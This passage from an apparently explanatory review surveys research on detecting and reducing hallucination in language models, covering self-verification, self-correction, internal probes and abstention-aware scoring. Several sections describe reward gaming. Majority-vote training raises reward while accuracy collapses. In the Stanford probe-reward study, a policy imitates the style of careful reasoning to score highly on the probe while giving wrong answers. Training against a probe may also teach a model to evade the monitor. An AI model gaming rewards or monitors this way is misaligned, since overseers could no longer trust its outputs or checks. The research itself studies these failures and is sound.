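Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found the same problem in Llama 3 8B. On a set of questions based on Wikipedia, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical across ten runs. They trained the model to phrase its answers in more varied ways instead of changing the detector.

The training uses two kinds of example. In the first, each question comes with several correct answers that mean the same thing but are worded differently, and the model learns to imitate all of them. The second uses DPO, with a varied list of correct phrasings as the preferred output and a repetitive list as the rejected one. Neither kind teaches the model to vary the facts, but the researchers found that after training, its answers varied in meaning mainly when it was hallucinating. This is probably because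 a model that strongly favors one answer can reword it without changing its meaning, while a model that only slightly favors one drifts to other answers.

For Llama 3, training on varied answers raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.778 to 0.807 on trivia and from 0.705 to 0.749 on the Wikipedia questions. With the threshold set so that 80% of correct answers passed, the share of hallucinations that also passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on questions from Google searches and from 30.3% to 22.4% on the Wikipedia questions.

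Two results weaken the case for the method. Ordinary training on single correct answers also improved detection in most cases, and on the Google questions it helped Llama 3 more than imitating varied answers did (0.745 against 0.711). The imitation training also lowered Llama 3's accuracy on trivia from 69.3% to 60.8%, although the DPO version left it unchanged. There is also no reason to expect rewording to expose something false that a model has firmly learned.

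### Chain-of-Verification

Self-criticism may reach errors that sampling misses, since it can approach the same fact from another direction. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, split the task into four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
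4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, so it left her off the final list.

The third step hides the draft from the model because models tend to repeat false statements already in their context. Similarly, open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions because the model tended to agree with whatever the question stated.

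The method relies on models answering narrow questions more accurately than broad ones. In one test, only about 17% of the names that Llama 65B listed were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. The researchers also used it to write biographies and scored them with FActScore. Multiplying the average number of facts by the score gives a rough count of correct and false ones:

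| Version | FActScore | Facts | Correct (approx.) | False (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Questions and answers in one prompt with the draft | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Each question in its own prompt | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| The same, with an explicit comparison step | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The full method removed about half of the false facts and very few correct ones, but it did not add knowledge. PerplexityAI, which searches the web, still did better on very rare facts.

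If the model has learned a falsehood, it may give the same wrong answer to the check question as in the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may confirm incorrect answers in this way. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest answering the check questions with a search tool, but that would make the method another form of checking against documents.

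### Reviewing an answer without outside help

A simpler approach is to show the model its answer, ask for problems and let it try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that this usually made answers worse:

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
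| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the answer key to stop the process once an answer was right, so the model could fix wrong answers but never spoil right ones. When the answer key was used this way, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

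Without the answer key, the model has to decide whether to change its answer, and these models judged that poorly. Asking them to look for problems may also push them to change their answers. The common-sense test was multiple choice, with wrong options that looked relevant, so GPT-3.5 often switched to one of them.

Whether a review helps depends on how many answers it fixes and how many it breaks. If a is the accuracy beforehand, f the share of wrong answers it fixes and b the share of right answers it breaks, then

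change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

When a model with 50% accuracy checks its own answers, it gains accuracy if the share of wrong answers it corrects is larger than the share of correct answers it spoils. At 90% accuracy, the first share has to be more than nine times the second. A model that is usually right can therefore lose accuracy even if it spoils only a few of its correct answers.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also compared self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computing time. In one method, several copies of a model debate a problem. With nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

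### Newer models and reasoning models

These results are from 2023, and newer models do better on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their answers without outside help. The logic problems in the first column ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, which are hard to find and easy to check. The other two columns show multiple-choice tests of reasoning and of expert knowledge:

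| Model | Logic problems | Reasoning | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview; 2.5 for expert questions) | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

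On the logic problems, the review almost never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On the reasoning test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues also had two stronger models rate how easily the answers in each type of reasoning task could be verified. Gains from self-correction tended to be larger on the types rated easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65.

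A gain on expert questions does not show that a model found its mistakes if its starting score was very low. Suppose a model scores 10% on a test with five options per question. Switching every answer to another option at random would, on average, fix a quarter of the wrong ones and raise the score to 22.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started higher, changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

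Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, already review some of their work as they go. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that open models often corrected them within the same response, even without special training for long reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that adding self-correction to reasoning models brought only marginal gains, and suggests this may be because their existing review leaves less for a separate one to correct.

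Small reasoning models still gain from revising their answers on some tasks. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision raised one small version of DeepSeek-R1 from 66.6% to 77.8% on questions about cause and correlation, and a larger version from 87.2% to 90.3% on school mathematics. Another version fell from 85.4% to 83.6% on yes-or-no questions.

The general conclusion drawn in 2023 is therefore out of date. Rechecking an answer now helps when the problem states conditions the model can test it against. Most hallucinations can't be checked this way. A question about Ellery's year of birth, for example, contains nothing the model can use to verify the date. None of these newer tests covers long factual answers, so the evidence for self-criticism there still comes largely from Chain-of-Verification, which used older models.

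### When agreement becomes the reward

If agreement among a model's answers is a sign of truth, developers could use it to train models without documents or answer keys. FactTune's confidence variant did this with a fixed set of preference pairs, while majority-vote training computes rewards as the model trains. The model writes several answers to a problem, the most common one is treated as correct, and every response that matches it earns a reward of 1.

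In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automated rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe large early gains. In one study, the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. They warn that the model had probably seen some popular test problems before, including some from AIME 2024, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

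Rewards can be more accurate than the majority because wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the policy writes eight responses, with GRPO subtracting the average reward of 0.25:

| Answer | Responses | Reward for each | Correct reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +0.75 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 9, 10, 15, 18 and 20 | 1 each | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

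Five of the eight rewards are right even though the majority answer is wrong, but training reinforces only that wrong answer, 7. Accurate rewards for the scattered errors do not help the model find 12, so the gains must come mainly from problems where the correct answer is already the most common.

A simple calculation shows how large those gains can be. Imagine 100 problems. On 60 of them, the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its accuracy is

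0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%

If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 60%. The model has learned nothing new about any single problem, and it can no longer solve the 40 problems it used to get right occasionally. In practice, training on one problem may also improve how the model solves others.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar result. After training, three models taken together had lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. Their average accuracy still held steady or improved, so it would not have revealed the loss.

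Longer training can entrench wrong majority answers and, worse, can make the model's accuracy collapse. Because the reward depends only on agreement, a model could in principle earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. In one majority-vote run, the share of accurate rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another case, answer accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward increased. One surveyed study tested several self-generated rewards on large collections of problems. All of them eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

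These cases come mostly from mathematics, but the mechanism would apply to facts too, and it would also make the detectors less useful. If a wrong answer gets five of ten votes before training, and two other answers get three and two, the semantic entropy is 1.03. Once training has made the wrong answer unanimous, the entropy is zero, so a detector that relies on disagreement between answers would miss the error.

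FactTune's confidence variant made biographies more accurate without collapsing. It probably avoided collapse because it used one fixed set of answers from the starting model, so the policy could not keep raising its agreement with itself.

A small amount of outside checking prevents much of the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if a program can verify a formal proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the problems were targeted, but not when they were picked at random. Only 25% to 39% of the answers one tool accepted were correct, yet counting its verdicts as extra votes still improved on plain majority voting. Using the same tool to discard answers made results worse. Methods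 that stabilize training without an outside check delay collapse, but they cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

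## Reading uncertainty from the model's internal activity

Sampling requires several answers to the same question, and self-review depends on the verdict the model puts into words. A probe needs neither. For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers and updates the list at every layer, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as likely falsehood, from those numbers. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

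p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers for one token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a false statement. Training adjusts only w and b. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, and it doesn't change the answer.

### Training a probe on long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag false names, dates and citations while a model is still writing:

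1. The model answers thousands of prompts that call for specific details.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, picks out the names, dates, figures and citations and labels each one. Details it cannot verify count as hallucinated.
3. Every token in a labelled phrase receives the phrase's label.
4. The probe learns to predict these labels from the activity at a layer near the end of the model.

The third step mislabels some tokens, because often only part of a phrase is wrong. If a model writes that Tomas Ellery was "born in 1871", only the last digits are false. The training therefore moves gradually from judging every token to judging each phrase by its highest-scoring token:

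loss = (1 − ω) × token error + ω × phrase error

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1. If the tokens of a phrase score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, the phrase scores 0.80. A false phrase needs only one high-scoring token, but every token in a true phrase must score low.

The labels contain errors. When the researchers planted 904 mistakes in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

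These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with small changes to the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The medical prompts were not in the training data, so what the probes learned generalizes to a new subject. Probes trained only on short trivia answers generalized less well, scoring about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

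The version in the last row can damage the model. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, similar changes cut the win rate against the original model to 34%. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original restored it to 53% and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

Even the better probe is too unreliable to act on automatically. When its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the true details in long factual answers, it caught 72% of the false ones. In an answer with 80 true details and 20 false ones, it would flag about 14 false details and 8 true ones.

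Obeso and colleagues also had the system stop and answer "I don't know" whenever a token scored above 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B then attempted 19% of a set of hard factual questions instead of 76%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 28% to 50%. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

### Why the inside may be more informative than the verdict

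Asking the model directly worked much worse on long answers. Obeso and colleagues asked both Llama models whether sentences they had just written contained a hallucination, and the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68. Training the models to answer this question helped only slightly.

Other research finds information inside models that their output does not show. By reading the internal activity at the exact words of the answer, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, detected errors better than existing methods. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ways of ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Across three models, a score based on internal activity revealed on average 40% more knowledge than scores based on the model's output.

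Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article by a company that studies how models work internally, suggests three possible reasons for the gap. Models also write fiction, so a model may not treat a request as calling for accurate recall. Earlier training may have rewarded confident invention. Or the parts of the model that register a doubtful fact may have little influence on the parts that choose the words. The article does not test these conjectures.

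*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether the statement is true. Hallucinations built on learned associations look much like true statements inside the model, and standard detectors miss them. The myth that people use only a tenth of their brains is probably one of these, so a probe may miss some of the same errors that sampling misses.

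It is also unclear how much a probe depends on what a particular model knows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, another model's internal activity worked about as well as the model's own. They suggest that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which could hide any knowledge specific to one model. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could detect hallucinations in another model's text with an AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Part of what probes detect may therefore be visible in the text, such as a suspiciously precise detail about an obscure subject.

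Results also depend on the kind of text and the task. Servedio et al. (2025) object that many earlier studies used artificial true and false statements, which are poor evidence about text a model writes itself. Obeso and colleagues avoided this problem by using models' own long answers, but Orgad and colleagues found that probes carry over only between tasks that need similar skills.

### Features as Rewards

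The paper behind Goodfire's article, by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), uses probes to supply a reward. The researchers worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and trained four probes on its activity:

1. The policy writes a long answer.
2. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends.
3. A second probe estimates whether the claim is false, and flags it if the probability is at least 0.7.
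4. In a separate prompt, the policy chooses to keep, retract or correct the flagged claim and writes a short repair.
5. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the repair, and a probe on that copy scores it. Corrections and retractions have separate probes.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the policy by comparing 32 attempts at each claim, much as GRPO does.

If the policy gives Ellery's birth year as 1871, a correction might be "actually, let me check that: Ellery was born in 1874". A retraction would withdraw the year and advise the reader to look it up.

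To train the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check about five million claims from Gemma's answers. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest. Gemini also graded Gemma's attempts to repair the unsupported claims. 15% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions.

Since retractions are so much easier, a policy could collect reward by withdrawing everything. The researchers therefore capped the reward for retractions and adjusted it during training to aim for three corrections to every two retractions. The original Gemma also served as a judge model and enforced several other conditions:

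| Repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, too long or badly formatted | −0.2 |
| Vague, or mentions the fact-checking set-up | 0 |
| Keeps the claim | 0 |
| Retraction | Adjusted probe score, at most 0.62 |
| Correction that fails a stricter test of specificity | Probe score, at most 0.65 |
| Specific correction | Probe score, at most 0.95 |

Training never rewards Gemma for keeping a claim, even a true one. Before training, Gemma kept more than a third of the true claims that the monitor (the pair of probes that finds and flags claims) had flagged by mistake. Afterwards it kept almost none. Gemma has learned to repair flagged claims, but whether it repairs a claim now depends almost entirely on whether the monitor flags it.

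### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduces hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts. Their detailed results, averaged over three runs, show where the reduction arises:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy writing on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy with repairs placed in the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
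| After counting the repairs' direct effect | 7.4 | 13 points |

The last row subtracts 3.1 false claims that the policy corrected or withdrew and adds 0.9 true claims that it wrongly changed. The original wording stays in the text, followed by the correction or withdrawal, so a reader still sees the false statement first.

Only the first 10 points come from a change in how the model writes, so someone who ran the trained model without the monitor would get just those 10. The model's answers contained 63.4 claims on average, against 63.6 before, so this gain did not come from saying less.

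The largest share of the reduction comes from inserting repairs while the model is still writing the answer. This keeps later statements from building on the error, and seeing a correction may make the model more careful. Much of this requires no training. When the original Gemma wrote its own repairs under the same monitor, the total reduction was about 31%. Reinforcement learning raised that to about 57%, and choosing the best of 32 repairs for each claim added about one more point. Training Gemma to imitate the graded repairs, instead of using reinforcement learning, gave a 39% reduction, though the researchers ran that test only once.

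Inserted repairs can also disrupt the rest of an answer. In one answer about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy wrongly retracted its claim to know of the case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues saw this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

### Missed claims, cost and grading

With repairs in the running text, the monitor caught 56% of the false claims (its recall), and 85% of the claims it flagged were false (its precision). The second probe had reached an AUROC of 0.94 in earlier tests, but in those tests Gemini had marked out the claims for it.

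Of the false claims the monitor caught, the policy then corrected 22%, properly withdrew 36% and mishandled 42%. So out of 100 false claims in the text, the monitor misses 44, the policy mishandles 24, and 32 are corrected or withdrawn.

The case for using probes rests largely on cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each, or $3,818. Having Gemini grade the same repairs with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064:

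32,768 repairs per step × 300 steps × $35 per 1,000 searches

This is about 90 times as much, counting only the search fees. But the comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked the five million claims twice, ten at a time, and graded about 660,000 repairs. At the same rate, with one search per request, this would cost roughly $60,000 and reduce the saving on a single run to about fivefold. Developers could spread that cost over several runs by reusing the probes. Cheaper outside checkers also exist, such as the one Chen, Asai and colleagues built, which uses web pages stored before training.

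Letting Gemma grade its own repairs in words would be much cheaper, but it worked badly. When the untrained model made 256 attempts to repair each flagged false claim, selecting one attempt using the probes gave a successful repair 34% of the time, compared with 22% using Gemma's written scores. A single attempt succeeded 17% of the time. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the policy hallucinate more.

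Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the final results, using the same prompts and search tools. If it systematically labels some kind of false claim as true, the probes will have learned the same error, and the evaluation will not show it. The researchers checked more than 500 of Gemini's labels by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed.

### A probe that selected well and rewarded badly

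A Stanford course project from June 2026 got the opposite result with a probe as the reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. This is a small study of a very small model, and it tests arithmetic, not hallucination. But a program can check every answer exactly, so any gap between the probe's score and the truth is visible.

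After ordinary training on correct answers, a linear probe of the model's activity at the end of its reasoning, just before the final answer, separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. When the probe picked one of 16 solutions the model wrote to each puzzle, accuracy rose 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. The same method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 8.6 points.

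Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's score as the only reward for 100 training steps:

| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Accuracy fell by 25 points while the probe's score rose almost to its maximum. A separate test of the first answer in each response showed a larger drop, from 55% to 24%. In a second run, which started from a weaker version of the model, accuracy fell from 29% to 7%.

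The second run shows most clearly that the policy had learned to imitate the style of careful reasoning. In the solutions used to train the probe, that style tended to accompany correct answers, so the probe had learned to detect the style as well as correctness. The share of responses with at least three stock features, such as "let me", "step by step" and numbered steps, was 15% after ordinary training and 100% after training on the probe, and these features were no longer meaningfully related to correctness. For example, when asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the policy answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

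The AUROC of 0.98 applied only to solutions the model wrote before this training, which are also the ones used for selection. Training on the probe led the model to write in a style in which nearly every wrong solution scored well.

Two designs that combined the probe with the exact checker did not collapse. The first multiplied the two scores, which capped the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1. The second used the probe to choose which four of every eight solutions the model learned from, while the checker alone set the reward. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1% with the first design and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% with the checker alone, but neither gain was statistically significant under the researchers' stricter analysis.

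### What might explain the different outcomes

The two studies differ in so many ways that no single cause stands out:

| | Prasad and colleagues | Yeung and Ramaswamy |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion |
| What earns the reward | Repairing a flagged claim | Solving a puzzle |
| Model the probe runs on | Frozen copy of the original | Copy updated from the policy each round |
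| What the probe reads | The whole repair | One point before the final answer |
| Other conditions | Readable, specific and on task | None |
| Weight of the drift penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Training steps | 360 | 100 |

Researchers commonly worry that training against a probe will teach a model to evade it. Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy with preventing this, because the policy can change its own internal activity but not the copy's. The Stanford report also calls its copy "frozen", but the researchers reloaded it from the latest policy every round, so changes inside the policy could reach the probe.

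Freezing the copy cannot be the whole explanation. The Stanford policy raised its score largely by writing in a certain style, and a frozen model reading the same text might have scored it just as highly. Freezing prevents one way of gaining reward without improving, but the policy can still affect its score through the text it writes.

The additional conditions may have helped more. They deny reward to vague or unreadable repairs, and the cap on retractions limits another easy strategy. After 60 steps, the Goodfire policy was properly withdrawing about half of the flagged false claims but correcting under 3% of them, fewer than before training. Corrections increased only later, as the adjustment made retractions less rewarding. None of these conditions tests whether a correction is true, so only the probe can catch one that is fluent and specific but false. In the Stanford combinations,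 by contrast, a program checked the answer itself, which is rarely possible for factual claims.

How hard it is to earn the reward honestly may also matter. About 85% of the claims Goodfire's monitor flagged were false, so admitting uncertainty was usually right, and Gemma could already do it. The small Qwen model could earn the reward honestly only by solving puzzles it often failed, and imitating the style of a good solution was easier. This explanation would fit both results, but neither study tested it.

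Goodfire's run had more than three times as many steps as the Stanford run that collapsed, so short training does not explain its success. However, the steps are hard to compare because the Stanford project used a much weaker drift penalty and a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, ten times as high. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might still lead their policy to evade the probe. The share of claims the policy corrected was still rising when they stopped.

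The most direct test would be to repeat Goodfire's training twice, once with the probe on the live policy and once with it on the frozen copy but without the extra conditions, and to have people or a different grader check the repairs. The reverse test would use a truly frozen copy in the Stanford set-up. It would be much cheaper, since that whole project cost about $265 in computing. Yeung and Ramaswamy also did not train on the probe's score at 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether even a slightly larger model would have learned the same shortcut.

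## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

Sampling and probes can estimate how uncertain a model is, but the model may still guess if its training never gave it a reason to say "I don't know". Tests and rewards usually give no credit for abstaining. Researchers have tried changing the scoring so that abstaining earns more than a wrong answer, or so that a model scores higher when it states its confidence accurately.

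### Why guessing pays

The best-known version of the argument is in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three co-authors. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model has to memorize them and starts out with gaps. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a newly trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, according to the paper, even if the data contain no errors. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), argued that later training can reduce such errors, but with some loss of calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right).

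Later training could also teach the model to admit its gaps. Kalai and his co-authors argue that current practice discourages this:

1. A model is often unsure, and its best guess has some probability p of being right.
2. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. A guess therefore earns p points on average and an abstention earns 0. Guessing is never worse, and it is better whenever p is above zero.
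4. Developers adjust their models to do well on these tests.
5. The result is models that guess.

A random guess at a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it earns an average of 0.003 points, which is still more than the zero points for not answering. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

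To support the second step, the paper examines ten popular tests. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. The fourth step has less support because the paper does not measure how strongly test scores influence training.

### Setting a confidence threshold

The proposed remedy is to subtract k points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining if

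p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test sets k / (1 + k) equal to t, which gives

k = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (The paper lists it as 2, but its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.) These are the average scores for answering, compared with 0 for abstaining:

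| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams use them. Kalai and his co-authors also recommend stating the confidence threshold in each question and using this scoring in mainstream tests, since a few specialized hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily scores better when the penalty is small, and one that often abstains scores better when it is large. If the threshold is stated, the same model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Testers can check whether a model does this by comparing its accuracy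 and error rates at different thresholds.

### Objections

A model with search can look up a birthday instead of guessing, but the OpenAI paper argues that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful. Search may not prevent other mistakes either, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Grading answers in three categories is also crude. It penalizes a wrong birthday as much as a wrong drug dose, and it doesn't account for the other ways a model can express doubt, such as hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. The researchers accept these limits. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that depends on the user and the application, so they settle for an explicit threshold, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

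A more serious difficulty is that the model's confidence has to reflect how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95% confident in a myth it has learned will state it even when the threshold for answering is 90%. Penalties during training could lower its confidence in that myth, but only if the checker has the right answer.

Instructions alone do not make models cautious either. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) told models that abstaining was better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they were confident. GPT-5 still gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

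### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Training a model with a right-or-wrong reward can make it less likely to say it does not know. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. An instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 7B refused to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also refused less often after training.

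The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution, and rewarded the model for refusing those:

| Result after training | Qwen2.5 7B: ordinary problems | Qwen2.5 7B: 10% unanswerable | Llama 3.1 8B: ordinary problems | Llama 3.1 8B: 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
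| Refuses unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Solves school mathematics | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Solves competition problems | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

Models that learned to refuse mathematics problems also began refusing factual questions. But nearly all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the study can't show how often the models refuse factual questions they could have answered. Training on a larger share of unanswerable problems also reduced accuracy. When half the training problems were unanswerable, the average accuracy of the base Qwen2.5 7B model on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

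A language model, o3-mini, wrote the unanswerable versions of the problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of its edits correct. Some of the incorrectly edited problems may still have had answers, in which case training rewarded the model being trained for refusing to solve them.

### TruthRL and three-valued rewards

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds a confidence threshold into the reward. A judge model compares each response with the known answer, and the response receives +1 for being right, 0 for abstaining and −1 for being wrong. If the model has probability p of being right, answering yields an average reward of 2p − 1, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 50%.

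GRPO applies this threshold without ever asking the model how confident it is, because the advantage of abstaining depends on how the other responses in the group turned out:

| Eight responses to one question | Average reward | Advantage of the abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 2 wrong, 1 abstains | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 right, 5 wrong, 1 abstains | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstains | −0.875 | +0.875 |

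Training discourages abstaining when right answers outnumber wrong ones in a group and encourages it when wrong answers outnumber right ones. TruthRL also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of this effect but not its direction. If wrong answers and abstentions both earned −1, a group of eight responses with no right answers would give the model nothing to learn from, because all eight rewards would be equal.

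The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved web pages, and compared several methods on its test questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" for questions the model always missed | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
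| GRPO, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and his co-authors would predict. The three-valued reward led to half as many wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points. The result was similar with two other judge models. Without retrieved documents, the loss of right answers can be larger. Across four question sets, Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

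Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold. If abstaining earns r, answering pays when 2p − 1 > r, or p > (1 + r) / 2. The researchers tried three values:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
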